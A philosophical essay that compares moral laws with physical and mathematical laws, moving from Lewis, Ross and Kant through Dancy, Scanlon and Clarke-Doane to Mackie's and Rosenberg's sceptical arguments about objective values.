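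C. S. Lewis points out that a falling stone is not following orders. The law of gravitation may therefore be a mere regularity, meaning no more than "what stones always do". But he argues that the moral law cannot mean what people always do, because nobody keeps it completely. He concludes that it is something over and above the facts about how people behave.

He also rejects several ways of explaining the moral law away. He argues that people don't call behaviour bad merely because it inconveniences them. A man who reaches the corner seat on a train before you is as inconvenient as one who moves your bag and takes the seat while your back is turned, but you blame only the second. He argues that morality is not an instinct either. Someone who hears a cry for help may feel an impulse to help and a stronger impulse to stay safe, yet judge that she ought to help. He thinks this judgment cannot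 be either impulse, because it decides between them. He also denies that morality must be a convention if people learn it from their parents and teachers, since children learn the multiplication table at school and people did not invent it.

C. S. Lewis then argues from the moral law to a power behind the universe. An observer who studied human beings as we study cabbages, without knowing any human language, would learn what people do but not what they ought to do. People know about the moral law only because they are human themselves. Lewis argues that a power behind the universe could not appear as one of the facts inside it, just as an architect could not be a staircase in the house he designed. It could show itself only within us, as an influence or a command to behave in a certain way, and he thinks this is what people find. He compares himself to someone who sees a postman leave packets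 at every house in the street and, because his own contain letters, supposes that his neighbours' do too. In the same way, he supposes that there is also a power behind a stone, though it compels the stone and only instructs him. He thinks this power must be something like a mind, because matter can hardly give instructions, but adds that this is still a long way from the God of Christianity.

Shafer-Landau could accept most of this argument, because everything before the step to a mind supports moral realism, not theism in particular. That step assumes that the moral law is an instruction someone has sent. Yet C. S. Lewis puts the moral law in the same class as mathematics, and few people think the multiplication table must have a sender. He could reply that the table does not prescribe any action. But then his argument depends on the claim that every "ought" must come from someone, and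 the laws of logic are a reason to doubt that. The comparison with the postman is also weak. Someone who has received many letters has good evidence about his neighbours' post, but Lewis knows only human beings from the inside, and they are very unlike stones.

C. S. Lewis thinks the moral law favours different impulses at different times. He compares impulses to the keys of a piano and the moral law to the tune, since each key is right at one moment and wrong at another. Even love of humanity, followed at all costs, can lead people to break agreements and fake evidence in trials. But if any consideration can sometimes give way to another, it is not obvious how any moral law can hold everywhere.

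### Duties and forces

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, compares moral duties to physical laws. He lists seven kinds of pro tanto duty, without claiming that the list is complete: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return favours, see that people are as happy as they deserve to be, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. An act can fall under several of these at once, so it may tend to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves someone's distress. Whether it is actually right depends on all its features together. Ross thinks the law of gravitation works similarly. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain way, but how the body actually moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

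Suppose that one rope pulls a 2-kilogram trolley east with a force of 4 newtons while another pulls it north with a force of 3 newtons. The forces are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the size of the total force, or resultant:

√(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 newtons

If there is no friction, the trolley accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, about 37 degrees north of east. Neither rope pulls in that direction, but both are still pulling. The acceleration has an eastward part of 2 metres per second squared and a northward part of 1.5, exactly what each rope would produce alone. If someone cuts the northern rope, the eastern one pulls just as before.

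A duty persists when a stronger one outweighs it, just as a force persists when another acts alongside it. Suppose Anna has promised to meet a friend at noon, and on her way she sees a child struggling in a river. She ought to rescue the child, even though she will miss her friend. Ross observes that people who break a promise for a good reason feel some compunction, though not shame, and think they should make it up to the other person. If the duty had disappeared, Anna would owe her friend no more than she owes a stranger. And if a lifeguard reaches the child first, Anna ought to go and meet her friend without anyone renewing the promise, just as one rope keeps pulling when the other is cut.

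But Anna pulls the child out and misses the appointment, rather than doing something in between, as the trolley does. She also cannot work out the answer as a physicist can, because duties have no unit like the newton and no rule like Pythagoras's theorem for combining them.

Ross shows how deep this difference goes by supposing that good comes in units. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and the acts are otherwise equal. If the only duty were to produce as much good as possible, it would be right to break the promise. Ross thinks almost nobody believes that breaking it would be right, and that only a much larger difference in good would justify it.

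Utilitarians, who think that the right act is the one with the best results, reply that the two acts are never otherwise equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in each other and breaking it weakens that trust. If each effect is worth 5 units, keeping the promise produces 1,005 units and breaking it produces only 996, so the utilitarian can agree with Ross. But Ross can raise the benefit to the other person from 1,001 to 1,011. Breaking the promise then produces 1,006 units after the loss of trust, and the utilitarian has to recommend it for a gain of one unit. Ross also imagines two men dying together, alone. One has made the other a promise, and whether he keeps it can have no effect on anyone else's trust. Ross thinks he should still keep it.

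So even if people could measure good, they would not know how much of it outweighs a promise. Ross thinks there are no general rules for comparing duties. Some tend to be especially strong, including the duties to keep promises and to repair wrongs, and the duty not to injure people is usually stronger than the duty to help them. Beyond this, people must judge each case after considering it as carefully as they can. He thinks the general principles are self-evident, but nobody is ever certain which particular act is right. A physicist who knows the forces on the trolley can deduce where it will go, but a person who knows all her pro tanto duties can't deduce what she ought to do.

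Ross also points out that gravity causes a body to move, whereas the fact that a remark is a lie does not cause it to be wrong. He thinks the connection is more like the one between two properties of a geometrical figure. But geometry has nothing like a conflict of duties. A triangle with two equal sides always has two equal angles, and no other feature of the triangle counts against this. So physics is a good model for how duties conflict, but Ross has to turn to mathematics for a model of the link between a lie and its wrongness.

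### Do physical laws have exceptions?

Ross thought that we can regard the laws of nature as holding without exception only if we distinguish tendencies from actual movements. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright doubted that this works even in physics. Two protons repel each other electrically roughly a trillion trillion trillion times as strongly as gravity attracts them, so Newton's law of gravitation does not describe what happens to them. Ross would say that the law gives one of two forces that are both really present. Cartwright thought that only the total force is real and that physicists use the separate forces to calculate it. After all, they can divide a force of 5 newtons on the trolley into perpendicular forces of 3 and 4 newtons, or into two perpendicular forces of about 3.5 newtons each, and the trolley's motion is the same either way.

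The ropes are a reason to doubt her conclusion. Spring balances attached to them would show 3 newtons on one and 4 on the other, so dividing the total force this way is more than a convenience. The forces between two protons are harder to separate, but they also have different sources, mass and electric charge.

Even if Cartwright is right about gravitation, her argument gives no reason to doubt F = ma, in which F is the total force. Newton's physics has a general law for what happens when several forces act together, and Ross thinks ethics lacks such a law. If her argument succeeds, though, defenders who want an exceptionless moral law cannot use gravitation as their model.

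The comparison between moral and physical laws need not involve forces. Frederick points out that many physical laws, such as the one about the speed of light in a vacuum, do not mention forces. General relativity explains even gravity by the curvature of spacetime rather than by a force.

Pietroski (1993), in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, compares moral principles to laws that hold other things being equal. Economists say that when the supply of a product increases, its price falls, other things being equal. The price may rise if demand also increases. Similarly, anyone who makes a promise ought to keep it unless a stronger obligation conflicts with it.

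Such a law could be empty. "You ought to keep your promises, except when you ought not to" is true but useless. According to Frederick, Pietroski answers that in each exceptional case something must interfere and explain why the law fails. In Anna's case, it is the child's need for help. That need also matters when nobody has promised anything, so the explanation is not made up just to save the principle about promises.

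Frederick distinguishes exceptions in which something outweighs an obligation from those in which something prevents it from arising. Tom has promised to take Geri to a ball and also to collect Spike from hospital, and the hospital discharges Spike on the evening of the ball. If the promise to Spike matters more, Tom should keep that one, but he still has an obligation to Geri. If Geri had forced or tricked Tom into promising to take her, he would never have had an obligation to her.

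The second kind of exception matters more for the claim that moral law is exceptionless. Ross could admit that the duty to keep a promise is sometimes outweighed and still maintain that every promise creates such a duty. If promises made under threat create no duty, even that principle must be qualified with "other things being equal". Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, needs the same qualification, because the size of the molecules, the forces between them and the shape of the container can all make a gas deviate from it. Frederick also stresses that a gas behaves as Boyle's law describes when nothing interferes, whereas people often fail to act as they ought to under a moral law even when nothing interferes with that law. Enoch and Gideon Rosen think that moral laws help explain particular obligations, while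 Robinson explains those obligations by the dispositions of the people involved.

### Dancy's ethics without principles

Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), arguing that moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all, a view known as particularism. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if a woman knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, then something's looking red is a reason for her to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons change in the same way. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to her, but it may give you no reason at all if you then learn that she stole it from the library.

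Dancy's view contradicts what seemed the most successful part of Ross's comparison. A rope that pulls north with 3 newtons of force adds the same northward pull whatever other ropes are attached to the trolley. If Dancy is right, what a moral consideration adds depends on what accompanies it. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work does not make the torture any better.

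Defenders of moral laws can reply that Dancy's examples only show that simple laws are false. A more careful law might require borrowers to return things to people entitled to have them. Even the drug example follows a general rule, to believe whatever normally goes with how things look to someone in your condition. Dancy doubts that anyone could complete these more careful laws, since new cases may always call for new qualifications, and he thinks people can judge well without them. Nobody has fully listed the conditions under which a promise creates a duty, but this does not prove that there is no such list, and a law can be useful before its conditions are known, as Boyle's law was long before anyone could say what disturbs it.

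Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose a position between these two. A statement such as "fish eggs develop into fish" seems true even though other animals eat most of the eggs, because it describes what the eggs do in conditions that are especially important for understanding them. "Lying is wrong" might be true in a similar way. *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* (Tsu 2009) argues that moral principles read this way are not plausibly true. One difficulty is choosing the special conditions. Biologists can say what an egg needs in order to develop, but it is hard to say which conditions are right for judging lies without already having a view about when lying is wrong.

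If Dancy is right, moral laws are not exceptionless even in Ross's weaker sense. In some cases, the fact that an act would break a promise, or even kill someone, might not count against it at all. But Dancy is a moral realist. He thinks a particular killing can be wrong whatever anyone believes about it, without any general law making it wrong.

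## Moral law modelled on reason or mathematics instead of physics

A philosopher can reject Dancy's view and believe in universal moral laws without thinking they resemble gravitation. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that the moral law comes from reason and therefore binds every being that can reason. Some recent philosophers compare moral truths to mathematical truths, which hold everywhere even though numbers exert no force.

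### Acting as if a maxim were a law of nature

Much practical advice depends on what a person wants. "Save money if you want a comfortable retirement" no longer applies to someone who stops wanting one. Kant called such advice a hypothetical imperative. He thought a moral command must be categorical, meaning it applies whatever a person wants. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he reserved the word "law" for categorical commands, because people can escape any other kind by giving up the aim it serves.

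Kant thought this idea of a law is enough to work out what the moral law requires. If the moral law doesn't rest on any particular aim, it can only require that people act on principles fit to be laws for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "When I am short of money, I will borrow". So people should act only on maxims that they can will to be universal laws. Kant then restates this in terms of nature, since "nature" in its most general sense means whatever happens according to universal laws. A person should act as if her maxim were to become, through her will, "a universal law of nature".

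Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will". To test the maxim, he imagines it as a law of nature, so that everyone in need does this as regularly as stones fall. Nobody in that world would believe such a promise. The man could not get money by promising falsely, because nothing he said would count as a promise. His plan depends on the trust that his maxim would destroy if it were a law of nature. Kant concludes that the maxim contradicts itself and that the false promise is wrong.

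Other maxims could be laws of nature, but nobody could want them to be. A man whose life is going well might decide never to help people in trouble. Kant grants that the human race could survive under such a law, perhaps even better than it does now, when people talk about sympathy and then cheat each other. But the man may one day need help, and under his law he would have no hope of getting it.

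Kant thinks that people who break a duty don't want their maxims to become laws. The borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan needs other people to keep their promises. He wants the opposite law to stand, with an exception for himself, or just for this once. This is a more convincing account of what he does wrong than the claim that his maxim contradicts itself.

The results of the test depend on how people describe their maxims. Suppose a woman goes to the post office at three o'clock because it is usually empty then. If everyone did this, it would be full, so her maxim fails although she has done nothing wrong. Her maxim passes if she describes it as "I go when it is quiet", since people who all did that would spread out through the day. But the borrower can also choose his description. If his maxim covers only people with his name and birthday, it could be a universal law without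 anyone losing trust in promises. Kant's defenders can reply that this isn't his real maxim, because he would lie just as readily if he had a different birthday. That seems right, but people then need a way to identify the real maxim before they can use the test. According to the notes to the English edition of Kant's *Groundwork*, Kant later based only one ethical duty, the duty to help others, on universal law, and derived the rest from the principle that humanity is an end in itself.

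### Natural law as a model for judging maxims

The borrower uses the imagined law of nature to judge his maxim, not to predict whether trust in promises will collapse if he lies. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant writes that everyone knows that when a man secretly deceives someone, it does not follow that everyone else will do so. The borrower may well get his money without damaging the practice of promising. The imagined law is therefore not his reason for telling the truth. Kant calls it the "type" of the moral law, which means roughly a model that stands in for it.

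People need a model because the moral law concerns free will, and nothing anyone can see or picture corresponds to a will that follows this law alone. Yet actions are events in the physical world. To apply the moral law to an action, a person needs a law she can illustrate with concrete cases, and a law of nature can serve as the model. Kant allows her to carry over only its form, the fact that it holds universally. He warns against two ways of taking more from the model. One is to think good and evil consist in an action's results, such as happiness. The other is to treat the model as a glimpse of an invisible Kingdom of God. He considers the first much more dangerous because it suits everyone's inclinations.

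Kisner (2019), in *Kant's Analogy between the Moral Law and the Law of Nature*, connects this with Kant's definition of an analogy as a perfect similarity between two relations in things that are otherwise quite unlike. Kant's example compares rights with forces. If I do something to another person, I give him the right to do the same to me under the same conditions, just as a body that pushes another gets an equal push back. In Kisner's reading, moral and natural laws are both lawful, but moral laws apply to freedom and natural laws to nature.

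Moral and physical laws also differ in how they bind. For Kant, a perfectly rational will would follow the moral law as reliably as a stone falls. Human wills are imperfect, so for them the same law is a command they can disobey. Kant can therefore accept Montesquieu's point that people disobey the moral law, and attribute this to human weakness.

Since the moral law shares only the form of natural law, nobody could discover it by studying the world. Kant thinks observation cannot even establish that anyone has ever acted from duty. A man who keeps a promise may have acted from a hidden fear of disgrace, and experience cannot prove otherwise. Kant also refuses to derive the moral law from human nature, because it must hold for every rational being. Boyd's Martian, which poisons a city's water supply, may have no reason to care about human needs. Kant would say the moral law still binds the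 Martian if it can reason, whatever Martians need or feel.

Many people want this universality from morality, but Kant admits that he has only shown what a moral law would have to be like. When he states his formula, he leaves open whether duty is an empty concept. He attempts a proof later in the *Groundwork*, but even in the second *Critique* he says that human reason cannot explain how a law by itself could move the will.

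### Laws that come with being an agent

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts is already committed to the moral law. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which she thinks come from their conceptions of who they are. A teacher has reasons to prepare lessons, and a mother has reasons to look after her child. People can give up many of these roles, but they need some conception of who they are, because without one they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value being a creature that needs them, which she calls valuing one's own humanity. She then argues that valuing humanity in oneself requires valuing it in everyone.

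On this constructivist view, the moral law is universal because nobody can be an agent without taking it on. Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity and Evaluation* summarizes the view as holding that to say someone ought to do something is, roughly, to say that it follows from our "practical point of view". The law depends on agency, not on anyone's opinions about it, so people can still make moral mistakes by failing to notice what follows from their own point of view.

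The weak step in the argument is the one from oneself to everyone else. Someone might value her own humanity because it is hers. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private, so a person who treats her own pain as a reason must treat other people's pain as a reason too. But Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly consistent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula can understand that his victims have reasons to resist him without wishing to help them, and it is hard to find any contradiction in his outlook. He seems to be rational if rationality only means consistency, but if it also includes some concern for others, the argument is partly circular.

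David Enoch raises a different objection, which would apply even if agency did commit everyone to morality. He asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being that does much the same things without the commitments that supposedly come with agency. A constructivist can answer that whoever asks for a reason is already acting as an agent and cannot opt out. But a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess cannot opt out either, and he may still have no reason to care about winning. The constructivist can reply that the prisoner has a life outside chess from which to ask whether winning matters, while nobody has a standpoint outside agency. I think the constructivist's reply is strongest on this point, though it doesn't help with Caligula, who is already an agent.

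### Standards of truth in each domain

T. M. Scanlon also thinks that moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion, but he does not try to derive them from agency. He told Marshall in *what we owe each other* that he is not a Kantian. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) he starts from reasons themselves, which he defines as facts that count in favour of doing something. If a car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel, that is a reason for the driver to turn it, whether or not he notices. Scanlon thinks that only a more general truth about reasons could explain why this is so, and that it is confused to ask for an explanation that does not mention reasons.

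Russell's review, also called *Being Realistic About Reasons*, explains how the general truths relate to particular ones. A "pure" claim might be that if doing something would cause a person pain, she has a reason to avoid it. A "mixed" claim applies this to the facts. For example, sliding her hand along a sharp knife would hurt her, so she has a reason not to. If the knife were blunt, the mixed claim might be false, but the pure one would still be true. In Bhogal's examples of the window and the punch, too, the facts can change while the principles stay fixed. So Scanlon can keep this part of the comparison with physics while denying that the principles resemble physical laws.

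He can do so because he thinks each domain has its own standards. Mathematical reasoning settles whether there are infinitely many primes, scientific reasoning settles whether there are bosons, and reasoning about reasons settles whether the driver should turn the wheel. The one restriction is that claims in one domain must not conflict with those of another. Belief in witches fails because witches are supposed to cause events in the natural world, and science does not support this. Claims about numbers and reasons do not contradict anything in science.

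Mathematics shows why this is attractive. Seven plus eight is fifteen whatever anyone thinks, and nobody learned this through the number seven acting on their senses. If people could know only about things that act on them, they would have to give up arithmetic as well as ethics. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Scanlon thinks it is a mistake to imagine numbers and reasons somewhere outside space and time and then wonder how anyone could reach them. In his view, people learn about both by thinking about them in the right way. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, quotes an earlier comparison by G. E. Moore, who described a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he first took 5 plus 7 to be 25. Moore thought people make moral mistakes in much the same way, but that it is far harder to convince them that they have made one.

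Ronald Dworkin, whose outlook is close to Scanlon's, mocked the demand for moral objects by imagining special moral particles, which he called "morons", that act on people and so let them detect right and wrong. Dworkin thought that people could believe in moral truth without believing in such particles. Even if physicists found morons around every act of cruelty, someone would still have to argue that acts surrounded by morons are wrong, and this would be a moral argument.

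Scanlon accepts that the comparison with mathematics has limits. Mathematicians nearly all agree about what has been proved, and every question in arithmetic seems to have a correct answer. Scanlon does not expect every question about reasons to have one, and he denies that all the answers follow from a single principle, whether Kant's or any other. A domain can also turn out to contain much less truth than people hoped. In the nineteenth century, William James and Henry Sidgwick tried to study communication with the dead scientifically, and nothing coherent came of it. Critics can add Harman's point that physicists need mathematics but never seem to need ethics.

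Russell finds the claim that a domain's standards "settle" its questions ambiguous. The standards might determine what is true, or only what people are justified in believing. These differ because people can reason carefully from justified beliefs and still reach a false conclusion. If the standards determine only what people are justified in believing, Scanlon has not explained what makes claims about reasons true. Arithmetic seems to support Russell. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could write out yields every truth of arithmetic, so proof from such a list cannot be what makes them all true. Scanlon could answer that truths about reasons, like those of arithmetic, need nothing further to make them true. Derek Parfit took a similar position and wrote that reasons exist "in a non-ontological sense". Wodak (2017) admits to not knowing what to make of that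 phrase.

### Rival geometries and rival moralities

Clarke-Doane accepts much of the comparison with mathematics, arguing that moral beliefs are no less self-evident or provable than mathematical ones. His objection comes from geometry. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, if two straight lines cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines must eventually meet on that side. In hyperbolic geometry, a consistent alternative, they need not meet.

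Whether the parallel postulate is true has one answer if the question is about physical space, but in pure mathematics the answer depends on the kind of line, because the postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. Even people who think mathematical objects exist independently of us can accept this, and once they have said which kind of line they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. (Carroll compares moral premises with the same postulate.) Clarke-Doane calls this view pluralism and thinks it applies to much of mathematics, including set theory. One advantage of pluralism is that it explains how mathematicians could know what they know. They could easily have adopted different axioms for sets, so if only one collection of axioms were true, they would have been lucky to choose it. If each consistent theory is true of its own structure, any consistent axioms they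 chose would have been true of some structure.

Suppose ethics is like this too. Consistent moral theories disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. Perhaps we ought to kill the one, but letting the five die has a different property, which Clarke-Doane calls ought*. Then "We ought to kill the one" and "We ought* not to kill the one" would both be true, like the sentences about the two kinds of line. But anyone facing the choice still has to decide whether to do what she ought or what she ought* to do. She cannot settle this by saying that each answer is true of its own structure, because she can do only one of the two things.

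Horgan and Timmons used their Moral Twin Earth story against naturalists such as Boyd. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, extends it to non-naturalists. Scanlon's view is especially vulnerable, because he allows that a way of talking yields truths if it is well defined, coherent and compatible with other domains. Talk of an alternative to "ought", "ought*", seems to meet these conditions equally well. Constructivists face the same problem, because if the moral law follows from our practical point of view, some other law follows from an alternative, practical* point of view, and we can ask which to act on.

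Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact, even a moral one, settles what to do, because a decision is not a belief that could be true or false. He therefore separates the idea of a reality independent of us from the idea of questions with unique answers, though philosophers usually treat the two as one. Pure geometry may describe an independent reality, but its questions do not have unique answers. The question of what to do requires a single answer, although no fact supplies it.

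A moral realist might do better to compare ethics to arithmetic than to geometry. Clarke-Doane himself makes an exception for arithmetic, where he thinks there is only one truth. If a computer searched for a proof that 0 equals 1 from the usual axioms of arithmetic and stopped only if it found one, whether it ever stopped would not seem to depend on which arithmetic one prefers. If ethics were like arithmetic, there would be no rival moral truths to choose between. But arithmetic is an exception because people need it even to say which theories are consistent, and ethics has no comparable role.

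Sarah McGrath suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, just as some philosophers think that nothing could be almost like consciousness without being consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that his question would remain. To decide whether to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can save him. She does not also need to know that saving him would be good, so she can ask why she should consider goodness at all. This is less damaging to Scanlon than it looks, because on his view the child's danger is itself the reason to help, and anyone who treats it as counting in favour of jumping in has already accepted a claim about reasons.

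Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, doubts that the mere existence of rival properties matters. He defines "ought+" so that people ought+ to do whatever they ought to do, except help someone across the street on a Thursday. The property exists, but a woman who meets a blind man at a crossing on a Thursday will not hesitate because of it. Clarke-Doane argued that if knowing what we ought to do settled the matter, learning about a rival property could not reopen it. The example suggests that learning about one often does not reopen it. Eklund also asks what it means to say that the woman's deliberation is still unfinished. If it means only that she may not be moved to act, many realists already accept that. If it means that she has not reached her final conclusion, she may well have reached it when she judged that she ought to help.

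He thinks a better version of the challenge requires a rival concept with the same "normative role", meaning that people use its word to decide what to do, just as we use "ought". Another community's word might have this role by linguistic convention but apply to different acts. We ought to use our concept, and they "ought", in their sense of the word, to use theirs. Insisting on ours would then seem dogmatic, and neither side could ask which concept to use without already using one of them.

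A realist can avoid this by holding that a word's normative role determines what it refers to. Any word that people use to decide what to do, as we use "ought", would then refer to the same property, and at least one of the two communities would be wrong about which acts have it. A single morality would apply to both humans and Martians, but mathematics offers no support for this view of reference, since geometers can use "line" for either kind of line without anyone being mistaken.

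## The critics' case: a physical world with no moral laws in it

Critics of moral law think there is no property that makes an act right or wrong for humans and Martians alike. They believe in the world the sciences describe, which consists of particles and fields and the stars, rivers and animals these make up. Some of those animals approve or disapprove of what others do, and teach their children to do the same. Psychologists, historians and biologists can study all of this, and the critics think there will be no moral law left to discover once these researchers have finished.

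Most critics oppose murder as firmly as anyone else. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the words "There are no objective values", was a sceptic only about the status of morality. In a passage that LibreTexts' *JL Mackie* reprints, he distinguishes views about that status from moral views themselves. Someone can hold strong, conventional moral opinions while believing that they are only attitudes he shares with other people, and someone else can reject all established morality because he thinks it objectively evil.

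### Mackie's argument from queerness

Eighteenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that they thought all flammable things contain and give off when they burn. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, sets out Mackie's argument in the same form:

1. If there were moral values, they would be objectively prescriptive, meaning that they would demand certain conduct from people whatever those people wanted.
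2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral values.

"Queer" here means "strange", its older sense. Mackie writes that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". His model is Plato's Form of the Good, which people would pursue if they knew it. A good end would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, and a wrong act would have "not-to-be-doneness". Ordinary facts do not have this built-in power to motivate. Mackie thinks that learning a woman has just jumped into a river will not move a man to act unless he also wants to save her.

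Hallvard Lillehammer explains in *The Argument from Queerness* that Mackie does not reject objective values for their strangeness alone. Mackie accepts modern physics, including quarks and black holes. A black hole has mass and bends light, as other bodies do to a lesser degree, but nothing else in nature resembles a built-in demand. Mackie also accepts values that depend on human purposes and institutions. For example, a judge at a sheepdog trial can give the prize to the wrong dog, because the competition has standards. Mackie denies only that anything requires people to care about such standards, or about moral ones, regardless of what those people want.

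The other half of Mackie's argument is about knowledge. A witness to a beating can see the blows, hear the cries and predict the injuries, but Mackie thinks she could not learn through perception, inference or the analysis of concepts that the beating is objectively wrong. She would need a special faculty of moral intuition unlike her other ways of knowing. People do change their moral views, and often think the new ones are better, but according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*, Mackie would answer that they have not discovered anything about morality.

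Michael Huemer, who thinks people know some moral truths by intuition, replies that this kind of doubt would count against the senses too. Lenman answers, as Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a volume on such replies also describes, that scientists can explain how perception works, since light travels from an object to the eye and the brain processes the signal, but nobody has a similar account of how intuition detects wrongness. Lenman is right about that, but his point does not affect Scanlon, who thinks people learn about reasons by careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* also points out that the two halves of Mackie's argument are not independent, because people need a strange faculty only if moral properties are strange. If goodness is a cluster of human goods, as Boyd thinks, people can learn about it by ordinary observation.

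Mackie's claim that moral knowledge would have to motivate is easier to resist. An amoralist may know that stealing is wrong and not care. Lillehammer also describes a reply that resembles an old argument about illusions. Suppose a nurse correctly believes that she ought to report a colleague, and this moves her to do it. If she were mistaken but everything seemed the same to her, she would be moved just as strongly. So her belief moves her, not an objective value. According to an essay in Boston Review, Mackie cannot easily object, because he thinks people have moral beliefs, though false ones. If a belief can motivate someone without any mystery, knowledge can too.

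None of this answers Mackie's objection to reasons that hold whatever a person wants. Boyd and Railton avoid it by denying that everyone has a reason to do what is right. Mackie would say they are no longer talking about morality, because he thinks people who call an act wrong mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. Shafer-Landau and Kant agree with him that morality involves such reasons, so his objection applies directly to their views. They can reply that values exist even though they are unlike everything else. Mackie has not shown that this is impossible, and his argument is best read as a reason not to believe in more kinds of things than we need.

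Mackie also asks what connects an act's natural features with its wrongness. Causing pain for fun is wrong because it is cruel, but what does "because" refer to here? A moral law could connect the cruelty to the wrongness, though Mackie would count that law as one more strange thing. By that standard, a physical law that makes accelerations match forces is rather strange too.

### Does physics leave room for value?

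Some scientists and philosophers reach Mackie's conclusion with a shorter argument. The physicist Steven Weinberg expected that people who knew the final laws of nature would "find no standards of value or morality" in them. Kaufman (2017) quotes this in *Poetic Naturalism*, along with similar remarks by a biologist and two philosophers.

One of those philosophers, Alex Rosenberg, defends the view at length in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He says that the world consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of particles in physics, and whatever they make up, and that facts about these particles fix all other facts. He trusts physics on this because its success in prediction and technology would otherwise be an inexplicable coincidence. Newton removed purposes from physics, and Darwin showed how living things could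 seem designed without a designer. Rosenberg concludes that there is no room for independent values that human beings can somehow discern.

Rosenberg also thinks that natural selection gave people the basic morality that nearly everyone shares. If this morality were also correct, the match would need an explanation, and he rejects two. The first is that selection favoured the morality because it was correct. Rosenberg thinks selection favours convenient beliefs rather than true ones, and has left people with poor intuitions about physics and biology. The second is that the morality is correct because selection favoured it, but racism and hostility to strangers may have had evolutionary advantages too. He concludes that the shared morality only feels correct. He calls his view "nice nihilism" because selection mostly made people cooperative.

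Boyd has another explanation. He thinks evolution made people fairly good at recognizing human needs. If moral facts are facts about those needs, people's moral beliefs could be roughly true without this being a coincidence. Shafer-Landau cannot give quite the same explanation, because he denies that moral facts are simply facts about needs.

Carroll's version in *The Big Picture* (2016) is milder. He counts cells, trees and cars as real because they belong to useful ways of talking about the one physical world. He considers talk about morality useful too, but thinks people create moral values much as they create the rules of basketball. For a similar reason, he rejected Harris's proposal for a science of morality. Kaufman replies that Carroll's view makes values hardly more real than cartoon characters.

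To reach the conclusion that there are no moral laws, the argument from physics needs a second premise:

1. A complete list of physical laws would contain no standard of value.
2. Whatever such a list leaves out is not part of reality.
3. So no standard of value is part of reality.

Shafer-Landau would accept the first premise, but he could give the second the same reply he gave Carroll, that no science could confirm it. The second premise is also too strong, because lobsters are real and do not appear in the laws of physics. Rosenberg can say that lobsters are real because the physical facts fix the facts about them, since particles arranged in the right way make a lobster. But the physical facts may fix the moral facts too. Even non-naturalists such as Shafer-Landau and Moore think that moral facts depend on natural ones.

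A critic can answer that these cases differ. Someone who knew where every particle in a tank was, and what a lobster is, could work out whether the tank held a lobster, but a person could know every physical fact about an act of cruelty, and what "wrong" means, and still sensibly ask whether the act was wrong. This difference is real, but it comes from what people mean by moral words rather than from physics, so the argument from physics relies on something like Mackie's argument and adds little to it.

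In a related reply to Carroll, Kaufman argues that the absence of values from the natural sciences does not show that there are none, because scientists chose to leave them out of their descriptions. Belief in objective morality also breaks no known law of physics, since it does not require an exception to laws such as gravity. Like Scanlon, Kaufman compares moral truths with mathematical ones, such as the value of pi, which legislators in Indiana could not change when they tried to fix it at 3.2.

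He also accuses Carroll of inconsistency. If physics rules out norms, people cannot create them, because people are part of the physical world. Rosenberg compares trying to create norms to trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Carroll can reply that basketball players make rules without breaking any physical law, and that he denies only the existence of rules that bind people regardless of what they want or have agreed to. Kaufman thinks that rules without this authority are not moral rules. Mackie would agree, and would take this as a reason to say that moral rules do not exist.

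Rosenberg applies his premise far beyond morality. He concludes that there is no enduring self, that thoughts are not about anything, and that words have no meaning. Few critics of moral law want to go that far, and they do not have to. The Center for Naturalism's *Is Naturalism Nihilistic?* (2009) argues in reply that naturalism does not imply his view. But critics who want to keep beliefs and meanings need a reason to exclude values that does not also exclude beliefs and meanings.

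Weinberg was more cautious about what science shows. In a 2009 interview reported by Scientific American, he said that science cannot establish that the universe has no point, though scientists can say they have not found one. In a discussion on Counterbalance, he rejected George Bernard Shaw's remark that Darwin had done away with morality. He thought science leaves people free to decide what makes life worth living.

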